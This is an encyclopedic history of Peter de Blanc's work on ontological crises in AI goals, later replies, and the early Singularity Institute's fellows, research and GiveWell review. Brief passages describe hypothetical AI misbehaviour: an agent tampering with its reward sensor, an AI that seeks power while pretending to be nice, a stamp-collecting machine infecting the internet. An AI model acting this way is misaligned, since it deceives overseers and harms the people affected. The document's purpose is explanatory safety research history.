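In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc used "ontology" to mean an agent's model of the world, including the list of states the world could be in. The agent makes predictions and defines its goal in terms of this model. Programmers can write a utility function by hand only for an ontology they understand, such as one they designed, but an agent that could never change its ontology would not be very powerful. De Blanc therefore imagined an agent that starts with an ontology its programmers understand and later finds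 a better one. The old utility function assigns numbers to the old states, which the new ontology may not contain. The agent cannot make plans until it has translated its goal into the new ontology, a situation de Blanc called an ontological crisis. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild goals that depended on that faith.

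De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new model may not refer to atoms at all, which would leave the agent with a formula for temperature but nothing to put into it.

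One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which remain the same when the ontology changes. AIXI, for example, maximises the numbers that arrive through its reward channel. De Blanc found this approach unsatisfactory because the builders of an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. The agent may also manipulate whatever produces the signal. An agent rewarded for a thermometer reading could heat the thermometer and leave the room cold.

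### Translating the goal

De Blanc wanted programmers to write a utility function for one ontology and, before switching the agent on, translate it automatically into every other ontology the agent might adopt. He worked out a method for translating from an old ontology, O0, to a new one, O1, where both are "finite state models". Such a model has a finite list of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. It then produces a sensor reading with probabilities that depend only on the state it has reached.

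For each action x, a matrix T^x lists the probabilities of moving between states, with one column for each starting state. Another matrix, A, lists the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 show which ontology a matrix belongs to. The agent has the same actions and sensors in both ontologies.

The translation is a stochastic map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, so a new state's utility is the expected value of U under its distribution.

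De Blanc required φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should nearly match them state for state. To find such a map, he introduced a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new, which need not be an exact inverse. Together the two maps should let each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get something close to the new model's prediction. That is, φ⁻¹T0^xφ should be close to T1^x, and the same should hold in the other direction. The models' sensor readings should also match closely, so A0φ should be close to A1, and A1φ⁻¹ close to A0.

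He measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, D(P‖Q) is the sum of P·log(P/Q) over all outcomes. It is zero when the two are the same, and becomes infinite if Q gives no probability to something that can happen. De Blanc added up the divergences of all the columns and chose φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise the total:

Σx D(T1^x ‖ φ⁻¹T0^xφ) + D(A1 ‖ A0φ) + Σx D(T0^x ‖ φT1^xφ⁻¹) + D(A0 ‖ A1φ⁻¹)

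The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹A0φ and φA1φ⁻¹ in the two sensor terms, but matrices of those sizes cannot be multiplied that way. The version above follows de Blanc's verbal description.

### The corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc thought the agent should still go to the right end or, "stretching plausibility a bit", perhaps to the square before it.

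His program started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the total divergence. The best result of ten runs gave this φ, in which each column shows what one of the five new squares corresponds to:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

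The reverse map φ⁻¹ was:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave the four squares utilities of (0, 0, 0, 1). Translating it through φ gives the five squares utilities of (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so "right end" carries over exactly. This case is easy because the agent can sense when it is at the right end, and the sensor terms alone are enough to match the old right end with the new one. A goal defined by the sensor reading, which de Blanc wanted to avoid, would have worked equally well here.

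Two further calculations, not in de Blanc's paper, apply his matrices to harder cases. In the first, the original goal is to stand on the third of the four squares, which looks the same to the agent as the second. The new utilities are (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent should go to the fourth square, and the middle square is worth about half as much. This makes sense if the programmers wanted the agent one step from the right end, but if they wanted it two steps from the left end, it should go to the middle square. The old utility function does not distinguish between these wishes, because in a corridor of four squares the third square satisfies both.

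The other calculation uses the old model to predict where a step to the right leads when the agent starts on the middle of the five squares. The middle square corresponds to old square 2 with probability 0.503 and to old square 3 with probability 0.496. After the step, these become old squares 3 and 4. Translated back to the five squares, the prediction gives the correct square, the fourth, a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36. It gives about 0.50 to the fifth square, which is two steps away.

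This error comes from fitting five squares into four. If φ matched the middle square entirely with old square 3, a step right would always lead to the old right end, and the old model would never predict the fourth square, making the divergence infinite. Splitting the middle square in half avoids that. De Blanc observed that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the two ends, but the middle of the five squares returns to itself with probability only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as the second square or the fourth.

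### Limits and replies

De Blanc had discussed these ideas with Roko Mijic in 2009, and he thanked Steve Rayhawk for extensive criticism of drafts. He wrote that he wanted to open the subject rather than close it, and he called the method ad hoc. It works only for finite state models and needs too much computation for large ones. His program also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, so an agent's new goal might depend on which one it stopped at. He left open what to do about new sensors, continuous models or time steps of different lengths. He also suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their ontologies change, since this might help people build an agent that serves human values.

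Within days, the user jimrandomh linked to the paper on LessWrong in a post titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* (2011). One commenter thought that choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was at best premature. Another asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if the two distributions are swapped. De Blanc says which distribution he treats as the true one, but he doesn't explain why this measure is better than others.

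Thomas Colthurst made two objections in a reply that he wrote in 2013 and posted on LessWrong in 2018. The smaller one was that an agent seldom has to construct φ, because the evidence for a new ontology usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities. His larger objection was that U∘φ may not be what the agent wants. Suppose an agent believes that a line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and prefers higher numbers, then finds that there are a hundred positions, ten for each old one. If φ rounds down, positions 30 to 39 all have the same utility, and the agent has no reason to move from 30 to 39, though a smooth rise in utility would be more natural. A commenter replied that φ is stochastic, so the averages can rise smoothly. The value of 0.496 for the middle square shows that intermediate utilities are possible,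 but de Blanc's criterion rewards accurate simulation and does not guarantee a smooth result.

Colthurst instead proposed giving the agent a prior over utility functions and letting it choose the most probable one whose averages agree with the old utilities. The prior would express "meta-preferences", such as a preference for smooth or simple functions. He acknowledged that someone still has to supply these meta-preferences. If an agent is cautious about risking one resource and then discovers another, its old goal doesn't determine how cautious it should be about the new one.

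In October 2011, Stuart Armstrong asked what would happen if methods like de Blanc's failed. He thought the AI would very probably still understand the world, since its own observations would have led it to the new ontology. It might be left with a scrambled goal that it could not influence, which he considered a low danger, or with an alien goal that it could influence. An AI with an alien goal would probably still seek power and pretend to be nice, but people might notice how strange its goal was. Armstrong rated the danger highest if the new goal was the old one with a lot of noise added, because human values are complex enough for the errors to be disastrous and the change would be hard to detect.

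His commenters doubted that an AI unable to influence its goal would be harmless. It might gather resources on the remote chance that it could influence the goal after all, or some of its subsystems might keep pursuing goals of their own. One commenter also questioned whether the crisis would happen in this form, arguing that an AI whose prior and goal share a single ontology would never abandon that ontology. It would either become confused or model the new facts within the old ontology. Its utility function would still apply, but perhaps no longer to what its designers had in mind.

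### Later work on the two problems

Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, from December 2012, combines de Blanc's two subjects. Mennen defined utility on the program that the world runs on and the agent's actions, so that the agent would gain nothing by tampering with its own inputs. He had to assume that utility is bounded, because otherwise the expected utility sum might not converge. Such an agent never needs to replace its ontology, since its hypotheses already include every program. But its utility function has to identify what its builders care about in any program, which is at least as hard as translating a goal between two known models.

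An agent with bounded utility may still have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that receives 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t. Its utility never exceeds 1, but it always does better by waiting one more step, and it gets nothing if it waits forever. They rule out such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference. In their setting, continuous utility functions are always bounded, so they also satisfy de Blanc's condition. However, these functions still apply to histories of actions and perceptions, so his objection to goals of that kind remains. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth does not attempt to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful, and does not expect doing so to be easy.

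The problem of translation affects almost any goal people might want to give an AI. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out with reference to de Blanc, everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models of tables and chairs, not in models of atoms and quarks. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved when a concept is certain to survive a change of model. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them by different hidden variables, and each agent's variable accounts for the whole connection between the parts. The first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever that is, if and only if the first agent's variable can be determined from either part alone.

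Temperature is one of their examples. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium can be determined from any reasonably large portion of it, and once the temperature is known, distant portions give almost no further information about each other. A quantum model that explains the connection between two portions must therefore contain enough information to recover the temperature, even if it never mentions atoms. This helps with de Blanc's first example. But the theorem does not cover utility functions or locate the temperature in the new model, and it assumes that the two models make the same predictions. In the corridor example, the old model predicts that three steps lead from one end to the other, while the new one predicts four.

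De Blanc's programmers also wrote the first ontology themselves, whereas *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that an AI agent today learns its world-model in training. The survey describes a theorem by which an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from an agent's behaviour, if the agent performs nearly as well as possible across many altered versions of its environment. But the technique starts from a known utility function, and in an ontological crisis the meaning of the utility function is in doubt.

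Some recent work on agents that revise their models avoids the crisis because the agents don't have to carry a goal about the world from an old ontology into a new one. The agent in *OPINE-World* (2026) plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unexplained rules. As it plays, it revises its list of objects and their properties and tries to infer the game's goal. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent updates its beliefs about causes, but utility is a fixed variable that it can plausibly always observe.

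Abram Demski (2025), in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, approached the problem by asking what to learn from a model known to be wrong. Learning Newtonian physics before quantum mechanics helps students. Similarly, nobody can write down a human utility function, but people can write down rough substitutes, such as counting years of healthy life. A powerful system trained on unlimited data from a rough model will eventually copy the model's mistakes. Demski proposed that each piece of this data should only shift the odds, for example from 2:1 to 4:1, and that the rough model's total influence should have a limit. An old utility function would then be evidence about the goal, whereas U∘φ treats it as exactly right. He had not worked out how to measure that influence, and he did not think the idea improved the chances of learning correctly in situations unlike the training data.

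## Hay, Rayhawk and the visiting fellows program

By February 2011, de Blanc was a research fellow at the Institute, which gave him room and board. The Institute also housed and fed Steve Rayhawk, who had criticised drafts of de Blanc's paper on ontological crises, and a changing group of volunteers called visiting fellows. The fellows program followed a summer internship that the Institute began in 2008, according to Timelines. In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers gathered in a big house in Santa Clara, California, to study and work on projects meant to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.

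That December, Anna Salamon opened the program to people all year round in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009). Salamon worked at the Institute and handled the applications. The Institute covered room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but paid no stipend. Fellows could do research on decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", write academic papers on questions such as how fast an AI might take off, help plan a popular book, or improve the LessWrong wiki. Salamon wanted capable people who aspired to rationality and cared about existential risk. Her long list of optional qualities included extraversion, a legal background and "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy".

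She also wrote that several brilliant people had failed to get in touch because they were unsure they were good enough. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he too had assumed he wasn't special enough to apply, even as an unpaid fellow.

The most detailed report from a participant is a comment on the LessWrong version of the December call, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. A Swedish software developer had spent five weeks of holiday at the house in 2009, working on the Singularity Summit's website, a forecasting site called The Uncertain Future, and papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton. The developer also read a lot, played games and discussed "weird forms of decision theories", and by December was back at the house, mainly to find a programming job nearby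 and donate part of the salary. Another participant from that summer had returned as a volunteer to write academic papers. Both were enthusiastic, but people who disliked the program had little reason to comment on a recruitment notice.

In *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, from May 2010, Salamon offered stays of a week to three months. She listed a tendency to win mathematics competitions among the useful traits. A reader who had taught high-school mathematics doubted this, because many competition winners only attempted problems they were confident they could solve.

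Another reader questioned Salamon's claim that the Institute was working on the world's most important task. The reader argued that its warnings might lead to regulation that prevented small AI accidents, and that the resulting complacency might then allow a large one. An early "AI Chernobyl" would instead have forced governments to act. Somebody asked what AI disaster could be big enough to get governments' attention without killing everyone. One suggestion was an AI that seizes a military compound and underestimates a Russian general's willingness to use nuclear weapons.

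Jasen Murray was running the program when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed him and other staff in February 2011. The fellows were then trying to model friendliness and formalise updateless decision theory. They were also thinking about ways to increase human intelligence and about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations. The staff thought the program had almost paid for itself through donations. Murray said it would end in its existing form at the end of March. A "Rationality Bootcamp" was to follow from the first week of June until mid-August.

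### Rayhawk's work on forecasting AI

Rayhawk and de Blanc had been surveying the AGI literature before the interview. By then Rayhawk was preparing a position paper (a demonstration, according to a correction by Murray) for the 2011 AGI conference at Google. It is unclear whether he finished the survey or the conference work.

His earlier work on The Uncertain Future is better documented. The Institute started the project in 2008 and had the site online by October 2009. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) described it in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, at a conference on computing and philosophy in Spain. Their co-authors were Michael Anissimov, the Institute's media director, and two visiting fellows, Thomas McCabe and Rolf Nelson. They objected that the best-known futurists each described a single future, and that even experts become too confident in a scenario that is easy to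 picture.

Users of the site enter a separate probability distribution for each of several factors, including how long Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) will continue, how much computing power a model of the brain would need, and how likely a nuclear war is. Users who know nothing about nuclear war can adopt one of the expert opinions shown beside the question. The site then combines the answers in a continuous-time Bayes net, a model of how linked uncertain events unfold, and calculates the probabilities of different futures.

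People are often surprised by how improbable their favourite story is. If a story depends on five independent developments, each with an 80% chance of going as expected, its probability is only 33%. Two users who disagree about AI can also find out which factor they disagree about.

Most answers take the form of a log-normal distribution, which suits quantities that people can only estimate to within some factor. For dates, the site counts years from 1950. Suppose a user's best guess for some technology is 2050, 100 years after 1950, and the user is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way. The site then puts about two-thirds of the probability between 2017 and 2100, a range that extends further after the best guess than before it.

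The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* concedes that the model makes a large simplification by treating a user's uncertainties as independent. For example, an AI copied from the brain needs both powerful hardware and good brain scans, and both requirements rise if programmers must copy every neuron. Suppose a user gives each requirement a 50% chance of being met by 2040. The chance that both are met is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if they are always met or missed together. The site can therefore make a user's forecast worse than a plain guess, and its makers recommended comparing the two.

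Rayhawk's second paper with Salamon was about one factor that affects many of the others. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) asked whether efficient general intelligence follows from a few simple principles, as in physics, or must be a collection of special-case solutions. In the first case, human-level AI could arrive suddenly, through a single conceptual breakthrough. In the second, it would come through the gradual accumulation of hardware or programming tricks. The answer also affects whether anyone can design a powerful AI transparent enough to be demonstrably safe, which might be easier if the principles are simple. Salamon and colleagues suggested looking for evidence in the evolution of animal intelligence and the record of AI research.

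### Hay and the value of a computation

Nick Hay's post at the Institute, and the years he held it, cannot be established. Two short biographies, The Org's *Nick Hay* and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S.*, do not mention a post there. Hay came from New Zealand and earned two computer science degrees at the University of Auckland, with theses on optimal agents and on the kind of prior that AIXI uses.

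Hay also wrote a short thought experiment, *The Stamp Collecting Device*. A stamp collector builds a machine that can send data over the internet for a year. For every possible sequence of data packets, it predicts the final state of the world and counts the stamps collected. It then sends the sequence that leads to the most stamps, infecting the internet in the process. The device's complete design has no step for considering whether the collector really wanted this, though readers might expect one. Hay concluded that analogies with people are a poor guide to such a machine.

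No real computer could check every sequence. A program that plays Go can simulate only some lines of play before it must move, so it needs a way to choose which ones to simulate and when to stop. Hay worked on this problem for his doctorate at Berkeley under the AI researcher Stuart Russell. *Selecting Computations* (Hay et al., 2012), which the two wrote with David Tolpin and Solomon Shimony of Ben-Gurion University, develops a theory of how to make these choices. It builds on work by Russell and Wefald from around 1990 and on proposals from 1968. In this theory, the value of a computation is the improvement it is expected to bring to the agent's decision, minus a penalty for performing it.

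Suppose an agent must choose between a sure payoff of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Before choosing, it can pay to simulate the gamble. After s successes in n simulated trials, the gamble's expected payoff is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

1. Before any trial, the gamble is worth 1/2, so the agent can expect 1/2 whichever option it takes.
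2. A trial succeeds with probability 1/2. The gamble is then worth 2/3, and the agent takes it.
3. If the trial fails, the gamble is worth only 1/3, and the agent takes the sure 1/2.
4. With one trial, the expected payoff is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12.

The trial adds 1/12 to the expected payoff, so it is worth running if it costs less than that.

A "myopic" agent always assumes its next computation will be its last. Hay and his colleagues proved that whenever a myopic agent computes, the best policy would compute too, but a myopic agent often stops too early. If the first trial succeeds, a failure in the second would lower the gamble's value to 1/2, which equals the sure payoff. No result of a second trial could improve the choice, so a myopic agent stops. But two failures in a row would lower the gamble's value to 2/5, and the agent would do better to switch to the sure payoff.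 The chance to find this out is worth 1/60. Since the agent needs the third trial only if the second fails, it should continue if each trial costs less than 1/80.

For this choice, the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 trials, where c is the cost per trial. The limit is 22 trials when c is 0.01 and zero when c is 1/12, which matches the calculation above.

Other problems have no such limit. Suppose the success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, so that one success cancels one failure. If the cost of a trial is low enough, the agent should continue until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. There is a 4/9 probability that two trials return it to where it started (the paper gives 1/3, apparently by mistake). The agent could in principle compute forever, although the probability of a long run shrinks exponentially.

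Hay and colleagues used the theory to criticise how leading Go programs chose their simulations. These programs used methods designed for bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines and loses money on bad ones. Bandit methods therefore avoid options that look poor. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and bandit methods have no rule for when to stop simulating and make a move.

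In standard bandit problems, the gambler can also give each machine a score based on that machine alone and play the one with the highest score. This does not work for choosing computations. Suppose option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the agent can give up 0.2 of its payoff to learn the value of either. If a third option is known to be worth 0, learning A's value raises the expected payoff by 0.25 before that deduction, while learning B's does not raise it, because the agent would take B anyway. If the third option is worth 1, the gains are 0.25 for A and 0.375 for B, so the agent should look at B first, even though A and B have not changed. The researchers' approximate methods beat a standard bandit method in one-off decisions and in Go.

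The paper lists only the two universities as affiliations, and there is no evidence that the Institute paid for the research or directed it.

Later researchers used the theory too. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) trained a program to estimate the value of a computation. They used the fact that, leaving cost aside, this value lies between the myopic estimate and the value of perfect information. On a problem about when to stop thinking, the program came within about 5% of the best possible score. It beat the myopic policy by 7% to 36% wherever the best policy made more than one observation. The researchers also tested it on several gambles of the kind Hay had described. *Where Cognition Lives* (2026) cites *Selecting Computations* among the origins of its questions about when extra computation is worthwhile. *DeepJEPA* (2026), which cites a 2014 work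 by Hay, applies the same principle to a neural network that predicts the results of possible actions. The network can refine each prediction up to four times, continuing only while the expected gain is above a threshold.

### GiveWell's view of the Institute

Karnofsky had first given his view of the Institute on GiveWell's blog in June 2010 (GiveWell 2010). He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

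In the February 2011 interview, the staff said that the fellows program cost about $15,000 a month and that the Institute spent around $500,000 a year in total. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey about $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. The Institute had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. Karnofsky's notes contradict themselves about the fellows' pay. According to one sentence, all of them received $1,500 a month on top of room and board, but according to another, only de Blanc, Rayhawk and Murray did. The second version is more likely, since Salamon had ruled out a stipend in her 2009 call.

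This money also supported work other than theory. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books on rationality, and Salamon and Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts, the Persistent Problems Group, to make sense of research on popular but poorly understood subjects such as nutrition. The staff had no immediate plans for using more money, but they thought a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once they had the theory and the team.

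Karnofsky agreed that unfriendly AI could destroy humanity, but he doubted that the Institute's work would help to prevent it. He gave his own intuition little weight because he knew little about AI, but the people he thought best placed to judge mostly ignored the Institute or shared his doubts. He also saw few impressive achievements, by which he meant things many people have tried to do and few have managed. The Institute had no patents or commercial products, and its publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance. He argued that a team with rare insight should be able to turn some of it into successes that outsiders can recognise.

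The staff replied that they were already trying to publish in academic journals and gain more prestigious affiliations. They said they had little to show partly because they had often changed direction, and gave the example of Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky abandoned after deciding it addressed the wrong problem. Flare was a weak excuse by 2011, since the Institute had cancelled it in 2003.

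They were less sure about patents and products. They wanted Friendly AI to come before unfriendly AI, and publishing generally useful knowledge about AGI could help the wrong project finish first. Karnofsky answered that people with unique insights should be able to produce something harmless, such as better speech recognition or translation. That would bring in money and prestige and test whether the insights were real. The danger the staff described is a coherent reason for secrecy, but secrecy keeps donors from knowing whether a group has any insights.

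The staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as their most impressive supporters. Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of the Institute's ideas and had found none. Karnofsky later asked him whether the Institute had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn replied that he knew little about the Institute's research output, and that its most important contribution by far was "pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place" (GiveWell, 2011).

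Karnofsky's full review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, appeared in May 2012. By then he was willing to dispute the theory itself. He thought an AGI would be more than 90% likely to cause disaster even if a hundred experts had checked its goal, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He suggested building "tools" instead of agents. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. Some of the Institute's supporters had told him that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either.

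He wrote that his view of the Institute's achievements had not changed since 2011. He thought it published little for the number of people it had, and its core staff seemed more occupied with LessWrong posts and rationality training than with AI or theory. He had seen no admission that it had fallen short and no clear measure for judging it in future. He was also troubled by the theft of $118,803 in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget. Willey had uncovered the theft while she was an intern.

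Karnofsky had a better impression of the new leadership. Muehlhauser, who read a draft of the review, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or wrong in ways that the Institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this reply significantly in the Institute's favour, but GiveWell still did not recommend donating to it.
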